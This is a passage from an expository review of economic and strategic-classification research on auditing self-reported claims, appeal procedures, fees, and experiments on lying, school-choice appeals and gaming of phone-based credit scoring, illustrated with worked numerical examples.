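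With no penalty and no filing cost, the deterrence condition requires that false claims are certain to be detected. The procedure therefore checks every winner whose claim affected the outcome. It saves on checks only when all claims except the favoured applicant's are modest, and in those cases it gives up on finding the best applicant. Ben may then lose to Anna, the favoured applicant, even though his project is better and nobody has checked either of them. His complaint would be justified, but if the agency reopened all such cases, it would on average spend more on checks than it gained from better choices. The agency does best to favour an applicant who would be expensive to check, or whose value is likely to be high or fairly predictable.

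In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), the decision maker verifies the winner's claim only after awarding the prize, and can impose only a limited penalty if the claim is false. With many applicants, the best procedure shortlists everyone above a threshold and a fraction of those below it, then picks the winner from the shortlist at random.

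The places for people below the threshold give them a reason to be honest. Suppose the penalty takes 70% of the prize's value from a winner who lied. Someone below the threshold who lies is sure to make the shortlist, but keeps only 30% of the value if she wins. If she is honest and wins, she keeps all of it, so she has no reason to lie as long as at least 30% of people like her make the shortlist. A decision maker with weaker penalties therefore has to shortlist a larger share of the people below the threshold to keep them honest.

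With few applicants, the highest claim wins, but the procedure sets a minimum and a maximum claim. The maximum reduces what an applicant can gain from an extreme lie, because the liar only ties with everyone else who claims the maximum. It also makes the strongest cases look the same as the worst exaggerations, as a top answer on an appeal form does. A decision maker that can only lightly punish applicants who win with false claims may have to accept this.

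Checks can also be wrong. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, design procedures for people who report their own results, such as home exam marks or earnings. They find this much harder when verification is noisy, and their procedures for that case are good but not necessarily the best possible.

### Whom to audit

Agencies that allocate help to homeless people often combine government records with people's own answers, for example about alcohol or drug use. In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2021) ask whom such an agency should audit when it can check only a limited number of households. A household that fails an audit gets no help and pays a fine, F. If help is worth 1, the expected gain from lying is 1 − (1 + F) × the probability of an audit. This gives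 the deterrence condition above for the case where filing is free. Without audits, an agency that uses a fixed score can keep people honest only by ignoring their answers.

If everyone above a certain score gets help, the best policy is to audit all suspicious reports with equal probability. A report is suspicious if it puts the household above the threshold and the agency's records don't rule out that the true answers would put it below. Suppose help goes to families with a child under five, and two families say they have one. The birth register confirms the first family's claim but has no information about the second. The agency should audit only the second. The probability should be equal because every lie that gets a household over the threshold is worth the same, so if the agency audited some answers less often, liars would give those answers.

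Finding the suspicious reports can be computationally infeasible. Estornell and colleagues prove that computing the best policy is NP-hard in general, because the records, the possible answers and the score can be related in arbitrarily complicated ways. The computation is easy if the agency can quickly tell whether a family's records rule out a lie that would matter.

Scarce resources make the problem harder. If an agency has 20 flats and gives them to the 20 highest-scoring households, the value of a lie depends on what everyone else reports, and a flat that the agency denies to a liar goes to the next household in line. Finding the best auditing policy in this setting is NP-hard even with four applicants. Auditing a random selection of the 20 winners is a reasonable substitute. If the fine equals the value of a flat, 10 audits are enough to make honesty everyone's best choice. With only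 5, the gain from lying could exceed the gain under the best policy by up to half the value of a flat.

An agency may also find it hard to tell whether its policy works. Calculating the largest gain from lying is intractable even with two applicants, although simulation can often give a good estimate.

Estornell and colleagues ask whether one applicant would gain by lying while everyone else is honest. A fixed number of audits can deter that applicant and still fail when several people lie. Suppose F = 1, filing costs 0.05, and the bank with 1,000 refused applicants can carry out 50 checks. If it receives only the 100 valid appeals, it checks half of them, and a liar would lose on average. Six false appeals on top of those 100 lower the rate to 47.2%, and a liar then gains on average. If all 900 applicants without a valid appeal lie, the rate falls to 5% and each false appeal is worth 0.85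 on average. A bank can avoid this by committing to check a fixed share of appeals instead of a fixed number, provided it can find the staff if many arrive.

Their model also assumes that lying costs nothing unless an audit exposes it. If larger lies cost more, fewer audits are needed. In the earlier lender example, each unit of inflation costs applicants 5, and the lender needed a bar of 0.7 to keep out the unqualified. Suppose it instead sets the bar at 0.5, the score at which applicants qualify, and imposes a penalty equal to the value of approval. It must then audit half the applicants who show exactly 0.5, because someone just below can reach that score at almost no cost. At 0.6 it needs to audit only a quarter, because reaching that score costs an unqualified applicant at least 0.5. It doesn't need to audit anyone at 0.7 or above. In total it audits 5% of all applicants, every decision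 is correct, and no qualified applicant has to manipulate. The combined cost to the lender and applicants is lower than with a bar of 0.7, unless one audit costs more than twice what an approval is worth.

### Turning lies into recourse

A refused applicant may be able to change her features for real instead of lying about them. *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, by Estornell, Chen and colleagues, models her choice between this recourse, lying and giving up. She prefers recourse to lying if its cost is no more than the audit probability times G + F, where G is her gain from approval and F is the fine for a detected lie. With an audit rate of 20% and G = F = 1, she prefers recourse if its cost is at most 0.4.

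The best policy is to audit all approved applicants at the same rate. This holds both for a bank that cares only about its own returns and for an agency that wants as many people as possible to choose recourse. The analysis evaluates each policy at the equilibrium with the most lying, so it accounts for liars making each other safer.

The decision maker can also spend part of its audit budget on lowering the cost of recourse, for example by teaching people to manage debt. This is worthwhile if it cuts the cost of recourse by a larger percentage than it cuts the number of audits. In one illustration, giving up b audits to fund subsidies divides the cost of recourse by b + 1. A bank that could afford 9 audits should then give up 4, which cuts the cost of recourse to a fifth. Even a bank that cares only about its own returns would do this, because applicants who improve become profitable customers.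 But if some applicants value approval more than others, the bank's interests can diverge from the aim of encouraging recourse.

Applicants' average payoff falls as audits and fines increase, while the bank's rises. Total fines are highest at moderate levels of enforcement, because the bank rarely catches anyone when it audits little, and few people lie when it audits a lot. Estornell and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on four datasets about incomes, law students and loans. The datasets describe real people, but their choices between lying and recourse were simulated.

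These audits compare what an applicant reported with the facts, so they can expose misreporting but not gaming. An auditor who checked Marta's savings would find that the 3,000 euros she had borrowed from her brother were really there. In the model, every real change counts as recourse and makes the applicant a better customer. To catch gaming like Marta's, the bank would have to ask where the money came from.

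### A separate audit rate for each feature

Some facts are easier to fake than others, so a lender may want to check them at different rates. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, the lender chooses the scoring rule, an audit rate for each feature and the penalty together. The paper's main example has three features: income, which applicants can raise or fake; a credential, which they can earn but not fake; and reported assets, which they can fake but not improve.

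An applicant's payoff is 1 if she is approved, 0 if she is refused and −1 if the lender catches her faking a feature. Being caught therefore leaves her 2 worse off than getting away with it, so an audit rate of p lowers her expected payoff from faking by 2p. The table shows how much each way of reaching the approval threshold reduces her payoff.

| Way to reach the bar | No audits | 5% audit rate | 40% audit rate |
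|---|---|---|---|
| Fake assets | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income honestly | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

At an audit rate of 5%, the applicant fakes her assets, but at 40% she earns the credential instead. The lender could get the same result with fewer audits by checking assets at a rate of 20% and income at 15%, which is enough to make faking either one at least as expensive as earning the credential. If it audited only assets, she would fake her income.

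The lender can audit less often because she has an honest alternative. Earning the credential gains her 0.4, so she would lie only if lying gained her more than 0.4, instead of more than zero. If she had no honest way to qualify, the lender would have to audit assets at a rate of 40% instead of 20%. Workable advice on recourse can therefore reduce the number of false appeals that a lender has to catch.

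Audits let a lender keep relying on self-reported assets. Otherwise it can only give them less weight or ignore them, which hurts honest applicants with savings. Audits are most valuable when a feature is informative, easy to fake and has a maximum, such as full marks on a test. If there is no maximum, the lender might be able to raise the bar until only qualified people find it worth reaching, as in the example with a bar of 0.7.

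The best audit policy usually allows some faking. Applicants differ in how much they would lose if the lender caught them, so a single audit rate deters only those with the most to lose. Deterring the rest may cost the lender more than their wrong approvals do. Choosing the best audit rates is NP-hard if applicants can fake different combinations of features and the lender has a fixed audit budget, because the lender has to cover every feature that a particular applicant could fake. The problem becomes tractable if the lender only wants to deter faking and can buy as many audits as it wants at a set price.

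In the basic model, a large lie is no easier to detect than a small one. If large lies are easier to detect, applicants may spread their lies across several features. Suppose the lender detects a lie that closes the whole gap 40% of the time and a lie half that size 10% of the time. An applicant who tells two half-size lies about different features faces a 19% chance of detection.

### Frequent checks or harsh penalties

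A check can also lead the bank to accuse an honest applicant, for example because her employer's records are out of date. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* assumes that the bank catches a liar with probability p and wrongly flags an honest applicant with probability αp, where α is less than 1. Suppose half the applicants are qualified, α is 0.1, approval is worth 1, the penalty is 1 and a false claim costs 0.05 to make.

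At p = 47.5%, unqualified applicants no longer gain by lying, and 97.6% of decisions are correct. If the bank raises p to 100%, it deters nobody else and flags more honest applicants, so the share of correct decisions falls to 95%. If it lowers p to 45%, unqualified applicants lie and only 70% of decisions are correct. Accuracy is therefore highest at the level that just deters lying, but a bank that doesn't know that level exactly should err on the high side. If more than about 95% of applicants were qualified, the bank would make fewer mistakes by checking nobody.

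The bank can deter lying equally well with frequent checks and a light penalty or with rare checks and a harsh one. Suppose that detecting every liar would cost 0.05 per applicant, that this cost falls in proportion to p, and that the harm of a false accusation is half the square of the applicant's loss, G + F. The firm in the model counts correct decisions and the cost of checking. A social planner also counts the harm to falsely accused applicants.

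| Penalty F | Detection needed | Honest applicants accused | Firm's payoff | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 9.5% | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 47.5% | 4.75% | 0.953 | 0.905 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.9% | 0.981 | 0.862 |
| 19 | 4.75% | 0.475% | 0.995 | 0.520 |

The firm prefers the harshest penalty the law allows, because it then needs fewer checks and wrongly rejects fewer good applicants. The planner prefers a penalty of 1, with roughly ten times as many checks as under a penalty of 19. If lying became more tempting, the planner would check more often and leave the penalty unchanged.

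The disagreement depends on the assumption that harm grows faster than the penalty. If harm grew only in proportion to the penalty, a penalty ten times as severe that fell on a tenth as many innocent people would do the same total harm, and the planner would also choose rare checks and harsh penalties. The assumption is plausible, since a fine that takes someone's rent money can also lead to eviction, but the paper does not test it on data.

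Penalties may also frighten away people with valid appeals. In the model, an honest applicant's appeal is worth G − c − αp(G + F) on average. When the penalty and the checks only just deter liars, p(G + F) equals G − c, so the appeal is worth (1 − α)(G − c), which is 0.855 in every row of the table. An applicant who weighs gains and losses this way would still appeal, as long as the bank is more likely to catch a liar than to accuse an honest person.

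People may not weigh a small risk of ruin in this way. If an honest applicant feels the harm as the planner counts it, her expected harm is 0.095 with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 19, it is 0.95, which cancels everything she could gain by appealing. She may also overestimate how common false accusations are. The objection is therefore much stronger against harsh penalties than light ones.

The argument is also stronger against penalties for losing an appeal than against penalties for lying in one. Suppose an applicant has a valid appeal but only an even chance of proving it. If every failed appeal carries a penalty of 1, her expected payoff from appealing is -0.05, so she doesn't appeal. If the penalty applies only to proven lies and nobody falsely accuses her of lying, her expected payoff is 0.45.

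The welfare analysis leaves out any way for a falsely accused applicant to contest the accusation. A second appeal would reduce the number of innocent people penalized. Some liars would also win these appeals, so the bank would have to check more claims to deter them.

### Fees and effort as a screen

Making all appeals costly may let a decision maker discourage false ones without accusing anyone. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals can correct mistakes cheaply because the people who lost have information about whether the decision was wrong. If mainly those with good cases appeal, a reviewer needs to check only a small share of decisions.

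Suppose a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals that people appeal and 20% of the correct ones. A reversal is worth 1 to the applicant, and preparing an appeal costs 0.05, so everyone appeals. With a fee between 0.15 and 0.75, an appeal is worthwhile only for people whose refusal was wrong. If preparing an appeal cost 0.9, nobody would appeal, but a subsidy between 0.1 and 0.7 would make it worthwhile for only the wrongly refused.

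People with valid appeals also pay the fee. A deposit that the decision maker returns to successful applicants costs them less, because it works like a small penalty for losing. In the example, a deposit of 0.2 deters people with false appeals. Someone with a valid appeal loses the deposit only a fifth of the time, so it costs her 0.04 on average, compared with at least 0.15 for a fee.

A fee works less well if applicants differ in wealth. Suppose a euro matters three times as much to a poor applicant as to an average one, and half as much to a rich one. The fee then has to be at least 0.30 to deter rich applicants with false appeals, but below 0.25 to avoid deterring poor applicants with valid ones, so no single fee does both. Some poor applicants can't raise the money at all, even if their appeal is valid.

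Requiring effort has similar drawbacks. A long form takes up people's time without raising money as a fee would, and it is hardest on those who have little time or who find forms difficult.

A fee can add to verification, but it can't make up for poor review. If the reviewer reverses 55% of wrong refusals and 45% of correct ones, only a fee between 0.40 and 0.50 deters false appeals without also deterring valid ones, and a valid appeal is then worth at most 0.10. If she can't tell the two apart at all, anyone with a false appeal has as much reason to pay as someone with a valid one.

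A fee that deters all false appeals can also undermine the review, because a reviewer could then uphold every appeal without reading it. False appeals would then succeed too, and a fee of 0.15 would no longer deter them. Shavell's model avoids this by assuming that the appeal judge draws no conclusion from the appeal itself. The legal scholar Edward Schwartz criticised the model, and in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, Shavell (1996) explained why he did not find the criticism of this assumption a problem. For a bank, the assumption amounts to instructing case workers to judge each file on its evidence, however many earlier appeals turned out to be valid.

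Schwartz also objected that the model lets people choose whether to appeal but treats the cases that reach the trial court as fixed. This omission matters for loans too, because a generous appeals procedure may attract unqualified people who would not otherwise have applied.

Even an honest appeal may not be worth hearing. Shavell (2010) shows that if the chance of reversal is low enough, an appeal costs more than the expected benefit of correcting a mistake. If correcting a mistake is worth 1 and an appeal costs everyone involved 0.3 in total, an appeal with less than a 30% chance of success isn't worth hearing. An applicant may still want to appeal, because she doesn't pay the reviewer's wages and the loan is worth as much to her even if the refusal was correct.

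### Applicants who can't judge their own chances

A fee can sort valid appeals from false ones only if applicants know which kind they have. Marta knows her income, but she can't know whether most equally good models would have approved her. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies job candidates with a similar problem. A firm uses a model to screen them, and those who pass take a costly test that reveals whether they are qualified. Candidates don't know whether they will pass the screening or whether they are qualified. For each group of candidates, the firm publishes what share of those who passed the screening in its past data were qualified.

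Candidates apply only if this share is at least as large as the cost of the test as a fraction of what the job is worth. Suppose the test costs 40% of what the job is worth. If the published share is 60% for one group and 35% for another, everyone in the first group applies and nobody in the second does, not even people who would have got the job.

Horowitz and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a firm can determine which groups apply by adjusting how its model treats them. They propose a fairness constraint under which the order in which groups start to apply depends only on the share of qualified people in each. A public body can then use subsidies to bring in groups that would otherwise not apply. Their experiments used real data but simulated the decisions to apply.

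A bank that published the success rate of appeals by occupation could create the same problem. Suppose cash workers win 35% of their appeals and an appeal costs 0.4. If they judge their chances only by the published rate, none of them will appeal, although about a third would have won. If the cost were 0.3, all of them would appeal, whether or not the bank had made a mistake in their case.

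## Laboratory and online experiments on manipulation and appeals

In most of the models so far, applicants manipulate whenever the gain exceeds the cost, and by exactly the optimal amount. Experiments can test both assumptions. They also provide evidence about s, the share of correctly refused people who would lie in an appeal. In the earlier example of 1,000 refusals, 100 of them mistaken, most unsupported appeals were false once s exceeded 11.1%.

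### Lying for money

In a typical experiment on lying, a participant rolls a die in private and reports the number, and the researcher pays more for higher numbers, for example one euro per spot. The researcher can't tell whether a particular person lied, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average shows that some people did.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 studies of this general kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. With the one-euro die, that corresponds to an average report of about 4.1, whereas people who cared only about money would all report a 6. Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments to find out why, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

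This is strong evidence against the assumption that everyone lies when nobody can check, but it is less reassuring for a bank that relies on unsupported appeals. With a coin instead of a die, giving up three quarters of the gain means one in four people who toss the losing side lie about it. If one in four of the bank's 900 correctly refused applicants lied, the bank would receive 225 false appeals and at most 100 valid ones, so no more than 31% of appeals would be valid.

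The share of liars could be higher or lower among loan applicants than in die-roll experiments. The gains in these experiments are small, and someone who wouldn't lie for two euros might lie for a car. A refused applicant may also feel that the bank has treated her unfairly and owes her the loan, a grievance that participants in the experiments don't have. On the other hand, a lie about a die roll leaves no trace, whereas Marta would have to put her name to a false income and perhaps forge a payslip, and the bank could ring her employer. The experiments therefore show that many people resist a small, safe lie, but they don't give a value of s for a bank or a welfare agency.

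### Misjudging which features matter

Applicants who try to adapt to a decision rule may misjudge what it rewards. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites work by Goergen and colleagues, who found that candidates present themselves as more analytical when an algorithm assesses them. This helps candidates only if the algorithm rewards appearing analytical.

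Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested how well people respond when they know the scoring rule. In September 2024 they recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each participant advised a family member on how to divide ten hours of preparation between the parts of a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart showed the true weight of each part.

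The researchers showed some participants only a résumé and a cover letter, and showed others an interview and a LinkedIn profile as well. They also made the weights on these parts either similar or clearly unequal. Each of the first four hours spent on a part added 5 points to its score, each of the next four added 2.5, and any further hour added 1.

When the two parts had unequal weights, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the résumé and two on the letter. The résumé counted for more than twice as much as the letter, so an hour that added 2.5 points to the résumé raised the overall score more than an hour that added 5 points to the letter.

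| Condition | Participants | Found a best plan | Put all ten hours into one part | Chose another plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 | 1 | 22 |

Only 6 of the 48 participants who saw unequal weights found the best plan. On average, participants gave the most important part 2.1 hours too few when there were two parts and 4.1 hours too few when there were four. In the four-part version, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, although any time spent there was wasted. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that people overestimate minor features or dislike leaving any feature unchanged. When the weights were similar, some participants instead spent too long on the résumé, which had started with the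 lower score.

These errors may lower an applicant's score only slightly. Suppose the résumé counts for 70% and the letter for 30%. The best plan raises the total score by 24 points, while spending six hours on the résumé and four on the letter raises it by 23.5. The half-point difference matters only to someone very close to the threshold. Real applicants may make larger mistakes, since few lenders or colleges publish their weights. The participants were also advising on an imaginary application and could only spend time on it, so the study measures how well people understand a rule but not whether they would cheat.

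Ebrahimi and colleagues show that such mistakes can help or hurt the decision maker, depending on who makes them. In the earlier lender example, only unqualified people inflate their scores when the bar is 0.5, so anyone who aims too low is correctly refused. When the lender anticipates manipulation and sets the bar at 0.7, only qualified people inflate their scores, so anyone who aims too low is wrongly refused.

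In one of their numerical examples, a firm knows exactly how applicants misjudge the weights and chooses its best rule accordingly, but still does worse than it would with perfectly rational applicants.

### A model with biased applicants

In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) replace the rational applicant with one who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. This applicant weighs losses more heavily than gains, judges outcomes against her own rough sense of where she stands, and overestimates small chances. Under the default settings, she treats a 5% chance of approval as about 11% and an 80% chance as about 68%.

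Loss aversion alone can change the lender's best rule considerably. Lv and colleagues count the cost of manipulation as a loss and give losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. If the lender's applicants felt their costs this strongly, they would raise their scores by at most 0.09 instead of 0.2. A bar of 0.7 would then shut out the 11% of applicants with true scores between 0.5 and about 0.61, all of whom are qualified.

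Lv and colleagues call this mistake over-defence, because the rule guards against manipulation that doesn't happen. The opposite mistake, which they call under-defence, occurs when applicants are so afraid of rejection, or so optimistic about a small chance, that they change their features more than the decision maker expected.

Most of the tests used simulated applicants. On six datasets, a classifier that allowed for these biases was more accurate than a standard one when the simulated applicants were biased. When they were fully rational, it was less accurate on three of the six. The researchers gave the simulated applicants the same kinds of bias that the classifier was designed to handle, so these results show what a decision maker can gain if real applicants have those biases.

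The tests on human data are more informative. They used two datasets from controlled experiments, one about hiring and one about medical treatment, which Ebrahimi and colleagues released with the 2025 version of their study. Allowing for the biases raised accuracy from 68.4% to 79.8% on the hiring data and from 71.9% to 78.3% on the medical data. It also reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual changes in people's features, by half on the hiring data and by about a third on the medical data. Some improvement is unsurprising because the biased model has four extra parameters for fitting people's behavior, but the rational model was still clearly worse at predicting these participants' choices.

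### Ranking schools when an appeal is possible

Participants could not appeal in any of these experiments. Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega (2026), in *School Choice with Appeals*, studied school assignment, where appeals are routine. Parents rank schools, an authority uses the rankings to assign places, and parents can then appeal against a refusal. Parents manipulate this system by submitting a ranking that differs from their true preferences.

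Two common procedures give parents different reasons to do so. Suppose three schools, Ashby, Brook and Cole, have one place each. Nora prefers Ashby, then Brook, then Cole. Owen's first choice is Ashby, where he has priority over Nora. Priya's first choice is Brook, then Cole, and Nora has priority over her at Brook.

Under *Immediate Acceptance*, every place a school gives out is final. In the first round, Ashby takes Owen and rejects Nora, while Brook takes Priya. Nora applies to Brook in the second round, but it is full, so she ends up at Cole, her last choice. If she had falsely ranked Brook first, she would have got in ahead of Priya.

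Under *Deferred Acceptance*, schools admit students only provisionally until the end. When Nora applies to Brook in the second round, Brook drops Priya and takes Nora, and Priya goes to Cole. Nora gets Brook by ranking the schools honestly. Economists have proved that no student can do better under this procedure by misstating her preferences.

Suppose Nora can appeal. Under Immediate Acceptance, she ranks the schools honestly, is left with Cole, and appeals on the grounds that Brook admitted someone with lower priority. The panel upholds her appeal and Brook makes an extra place for her, so Priya keeps hers. Nora no longer needs to hide her preference for Ashby to get into Brook. Cerrone and colleagues prove that appeals of this kind make Immediate Acceptance less open to manipulation in general, though some profitable manipulations remain. Under Deferred Acceptance, no student loses a place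 to someone with lower priority, so nobody has grounds for such an appeal.

Appeals also affect which procedure serves students better. Without appeals, when everyone knows everyone else's preferences and ranks strategically, no stable outcome of Immediate Acceptance is better for any student than Deferred Acceptance with honest rankings. With appeals, at least one such outcome is as good or better for every student. In the example, Owen and Nora get the same schools as under Deferred Acceptance, and Priya gets Brook instead of Cole. This improvement depends on Brook being willing to take two pupils when it had planned for one.

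Parents can appeal only to schools they ranked above the one they got, which gives them a reason to list an ambitious choice. Cerrone and colleagues quote an internet forum post advising a parent to rank a selective school above the safe one, so that she can appeal when it refuses her child. The restriction also keeps parents from bypassing the system. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2011 paper by Kojima, who showed that if parents could appeal to any school, they might as well rank none and wait for the appeal.

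### Grounds of appeal in England and Northern Ireland

An English panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have got a place had the school properly followed its admission criteria, or had those criteria complied with the national admissions code. It must also uphold an appeal if the parents' reasons for wanting the place outweigh the school's reasons for not taking another pupil. In Northern Ireland, a panel can uphold an appeal only if the child would have got in had the school applied its criteria correctly.

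Parents' honesty matters more when a panel weighs their reasons than when it decides whether a school misapplied its criteria. To check how the criteria were applied, the panel can compare the child's priority with the priorities of those admitted, which the authority usually has on file. The parents' reasons may include an illness, bullying or a difficult journey, and the panel may have to take their word for some of this.

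Cerrone and colleagues model these standards as two simplified rules. Under *strict* appeals, a student wins if the school admitted someone with lower priority, and loses otherwise. Under *probabilistic* appeals, a student with such a claim still wins, and every other appeal has a fixed chance of success, which represents the panel's discretion. About one in five appeals heard in England succeeds, but the rate varies greatly between local authorities.

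The strict rule goes further than the English and Northern Irish wording. Brook correctly followed the Immediate Acceptance procedure when it turned Nora away. A panel that asked only whether the school had applied its published rules might reject her appeal, although in the model it is certain to succeed.

### The experiment

The researchers registered their design in advance and ran the experiment at the University of Essex with 1,022 participants in 59 separate groups. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six treatments, which combined Immediate or Deferred Acceptance with no appeals, strict appeals or probabilistic appeals. Under probabilistic appeals, a claim without priority succeeded 10% of the time.

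Each participant played ten rounds in markets of seven students and three schools, with two places at each school, so one student was always left without a place before appeals. Participants knew everyone's true preferences and priorities, but not the rankings that others submitted. They earned 15 points for a first choice, 10 for a second, 5 for a third and nothing if they had no place. Each point was worth 5 pence and two of the ten rounds counted for payment, so participants could earn at most £1.50 from their placements, on top of a £5 fee for taking part. Filing an appeal cost no money but required a short typing task.

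| | No appeals | Strict appeals | Probabilistic appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rankings, Immediate Acceptance | 28% | 39% | 39% |
| Honest rankings, Deferred Acceptance | 29% | 32% | 33% |
| Average final rank, Immediate Acceptance | 2.33 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| Average final rank, Deferred Acceptance | 2.74 | 2.74 | 2.61 |

In the table, a final rank of 1 means the student got her true first choice, and 4 means she got no place. Appeals made participants more honest under Immediate Acceptance and had little effect under Deferred Acceptance, as the theory predicted.

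The evidence that appeals increase honesty under Immediate Acceptance is stronger for probabilistic appeals than for strict ones. Participants in the same group affected each other, so the most cautious test treats each group as a single observation. In that test, the increase is statistically significant for probabilistic appeals (p = 0.006) but not for strict appeals (p = 0.122). The estimated effects are about the same size, and each treatment had only nine to twelve groups, so the test may have been too weak to detect an effect of strict appeals.

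Participants were far less strategic than the theory assumes. Under Deferred Acceptance, no ranking can do better than an honest one, but only 29% of participants submitted an honest ranking when there were no appeals. About 92% of the dishonest rankings did not change the student's initial place, and the rest gave the student a worse one.

Under Immediate Acceptance, students can gain by misreporting their preferences, but participants did this poorly. Nearly two thirds of the dishonest rankings changed the student's initial place, and 60% of those changes made it worse. A decision maker who assumed that every misreport was a skilled attempt to beat the system would be wrong about most of these participants. Allowing appeals reduced the number of people who misreported, but those who still did were no better at it.

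### Gains before any appeal succeeds

Strict appeals improved the average final rank under Immediate Acceptance by 0.27. The initial assignment, before anyone had appealed, accounted for 0.16 of this, and successful appeals added the other 0.11. About 60% of the improvement therefore came from how people ranked schools when they knew they could appeal later. Probabilistic appeals produced almost the same split.

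Cerrone and colleagues stress that this breakdown divides the improvement by when it appeared and doesn't measure the separate causal effect of each stage. Each successful appeal creates an extra place, but the extra places can't explain the earlier improvement, because the initial assignment used the same six places in every treatment. The share of students without any place under Immediate Acceptance fell from 14% to 7% with strict appeals, and the researchers attribute that fall to the extra places.

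In the experiment, Immediate Acceptance gave participants better average ranks than Deferred Acceptance even without appeals, and strict appeals widened the gap from 0.41 to 0.68. The share of markets in which at least one student did better than under honest Deferred Acceptance and none did worse rose from 11% to 48%.

Probabilistic appeals gave some students grounds for complaint under Deferred Acceptance. Without these appeals, no student in any market could object that a school she had ranked above her assigned one had admitted someone with lower priority or left a place empty. When random appeals succeeded, some students moved to schools where they had no priority claim and left their old places empty, and at least one student then had such an objection in 35% of markets. A panel that upholds weak appeals can create new grievances among people who accepted their first result.

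### Hopeless appeals and missed ones

Many participants filed appeals that could not succeed. Under Deferred Acceptance with strict appeals, where no appeal could succeed, they filed 1,083 of 1,845 possible appeals. Under Immediate Acceptance with strict appeals, they filed 465 appeals that could not succeed, but only 166 of the 233 that were certain to win the student a better school. With probabilistic appeals, they filed 178 of 256 such certain appeals. In both cases, participants left about three in ten of these certain appeals unfiled, although filing took only some typing.

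Disappointment predicted appeals better than the strength of the case. Participants who got their true second choice were 31 percentage points more likely to appeal than those who got their first, and those left without a place were 51 points more likely. A valid priority claim made participants only 7 points more likely to pursue a particular appeal.

This finding is some evidence against Shavell's argument that appeals can correct mistakes cheaply because the people who appeal are those with good cases. Participants knew the priorities of every student at every school, which is more than most refused applicants know about a bank's decisions. Even so, their choice to appeal was a poor indicator of whether they were right.

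The missed appeals made outcomes slightly worse. Cerrone and colleagues calculated that if participants had submitted the same rankings but filed every appeal to a school they truly preferred, the average final rank under Immediate Acceptance with strict appeals would have improved from 2.06 to 2.01.

### Honest applications and honest appeals

Even a hopeless appeal in this experiment could not be dishonest, because participants did not have to state any facts when they appealed. The computer compared priorities it already held and, under the probabilistic rule, drew the remaining results at random. Participants could misstate only their preferences, and only in the first stage. The experiment is therefore evidence that a right of appeal can make first reports more honest, but it doesn't test whether people are honest when they appeal.

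The effect on first reports could matter for a lender too. If the lender sets its bar at 0.7, a qualified applicant with a true score of 0.6 inflates it because an honest application would fail. Like Nora under Immediate Acceptance, she misreports to get something she has a good claim to. She would have less reason to do so if she knew she could report 0.6, appeal, and have the lender confirm the score. The lender would first have to verify it, whereas the school panel can offer this protection because it already holds the priorities it needs.

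## Field trials and administrative records of manipulated applications

Many Africans now borrow through smartphone apps, and the lenders decide partly on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, by one estimate, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster generated phone data with 30 SIM cards, studied a lender's approvals for several months until he understood its rule, and took $30,000 in one day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites this case and reports a field experiment on how ordinary phone users respond to such rules.

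Researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about their phone use, including calls, texts and battery levels. Each week the app offered a payment that could depend on some of these facts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid participants according to how the app classified them. For example, someone might earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified her as having a high income. The app measured calls and texts directly, so participants could game the rule by changing their phone use but could not misreport it.

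### Measuring how hard a feature is to change

The theory assumes that the decision maker knows what manipulation costs applicants, but Björkegren and colleagues had to estimate it. In some weeks they paid participants the same amount whatever they did, which showed how each person normally used the phone. In other weeks they tied payment to a single behaviour, chosen at random for each participant. One offer was 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The rate also varied at random, and some participants lost money for each action instead of earning it.

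Suppose a participant normally makes x calls a week, and that making x′ calls instead costs her ½c(x′ − x)² in trouble and airtime. If each call earns her β, she adds calls until the next one costs her as much as it pays, which gives

x′ = x + β/c.

The researchers set β and observed the change in behaviour, so they could work out c. A shilling was worth about one US cent. At one cent per action, their estimates imply these weekly changes for a typical participant:

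| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra actions at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text her | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Adding 20 texts in a week costs a participant about 7 cents, while adding 20 calls costs 96 cents. Receiving more texts is nearly as easy as sending more, probably because one cooperative friend can send dozens, but getting texts from more people is much harder. A lender that wants to know how many contacts an applicant has should therefore count people rather than messages.

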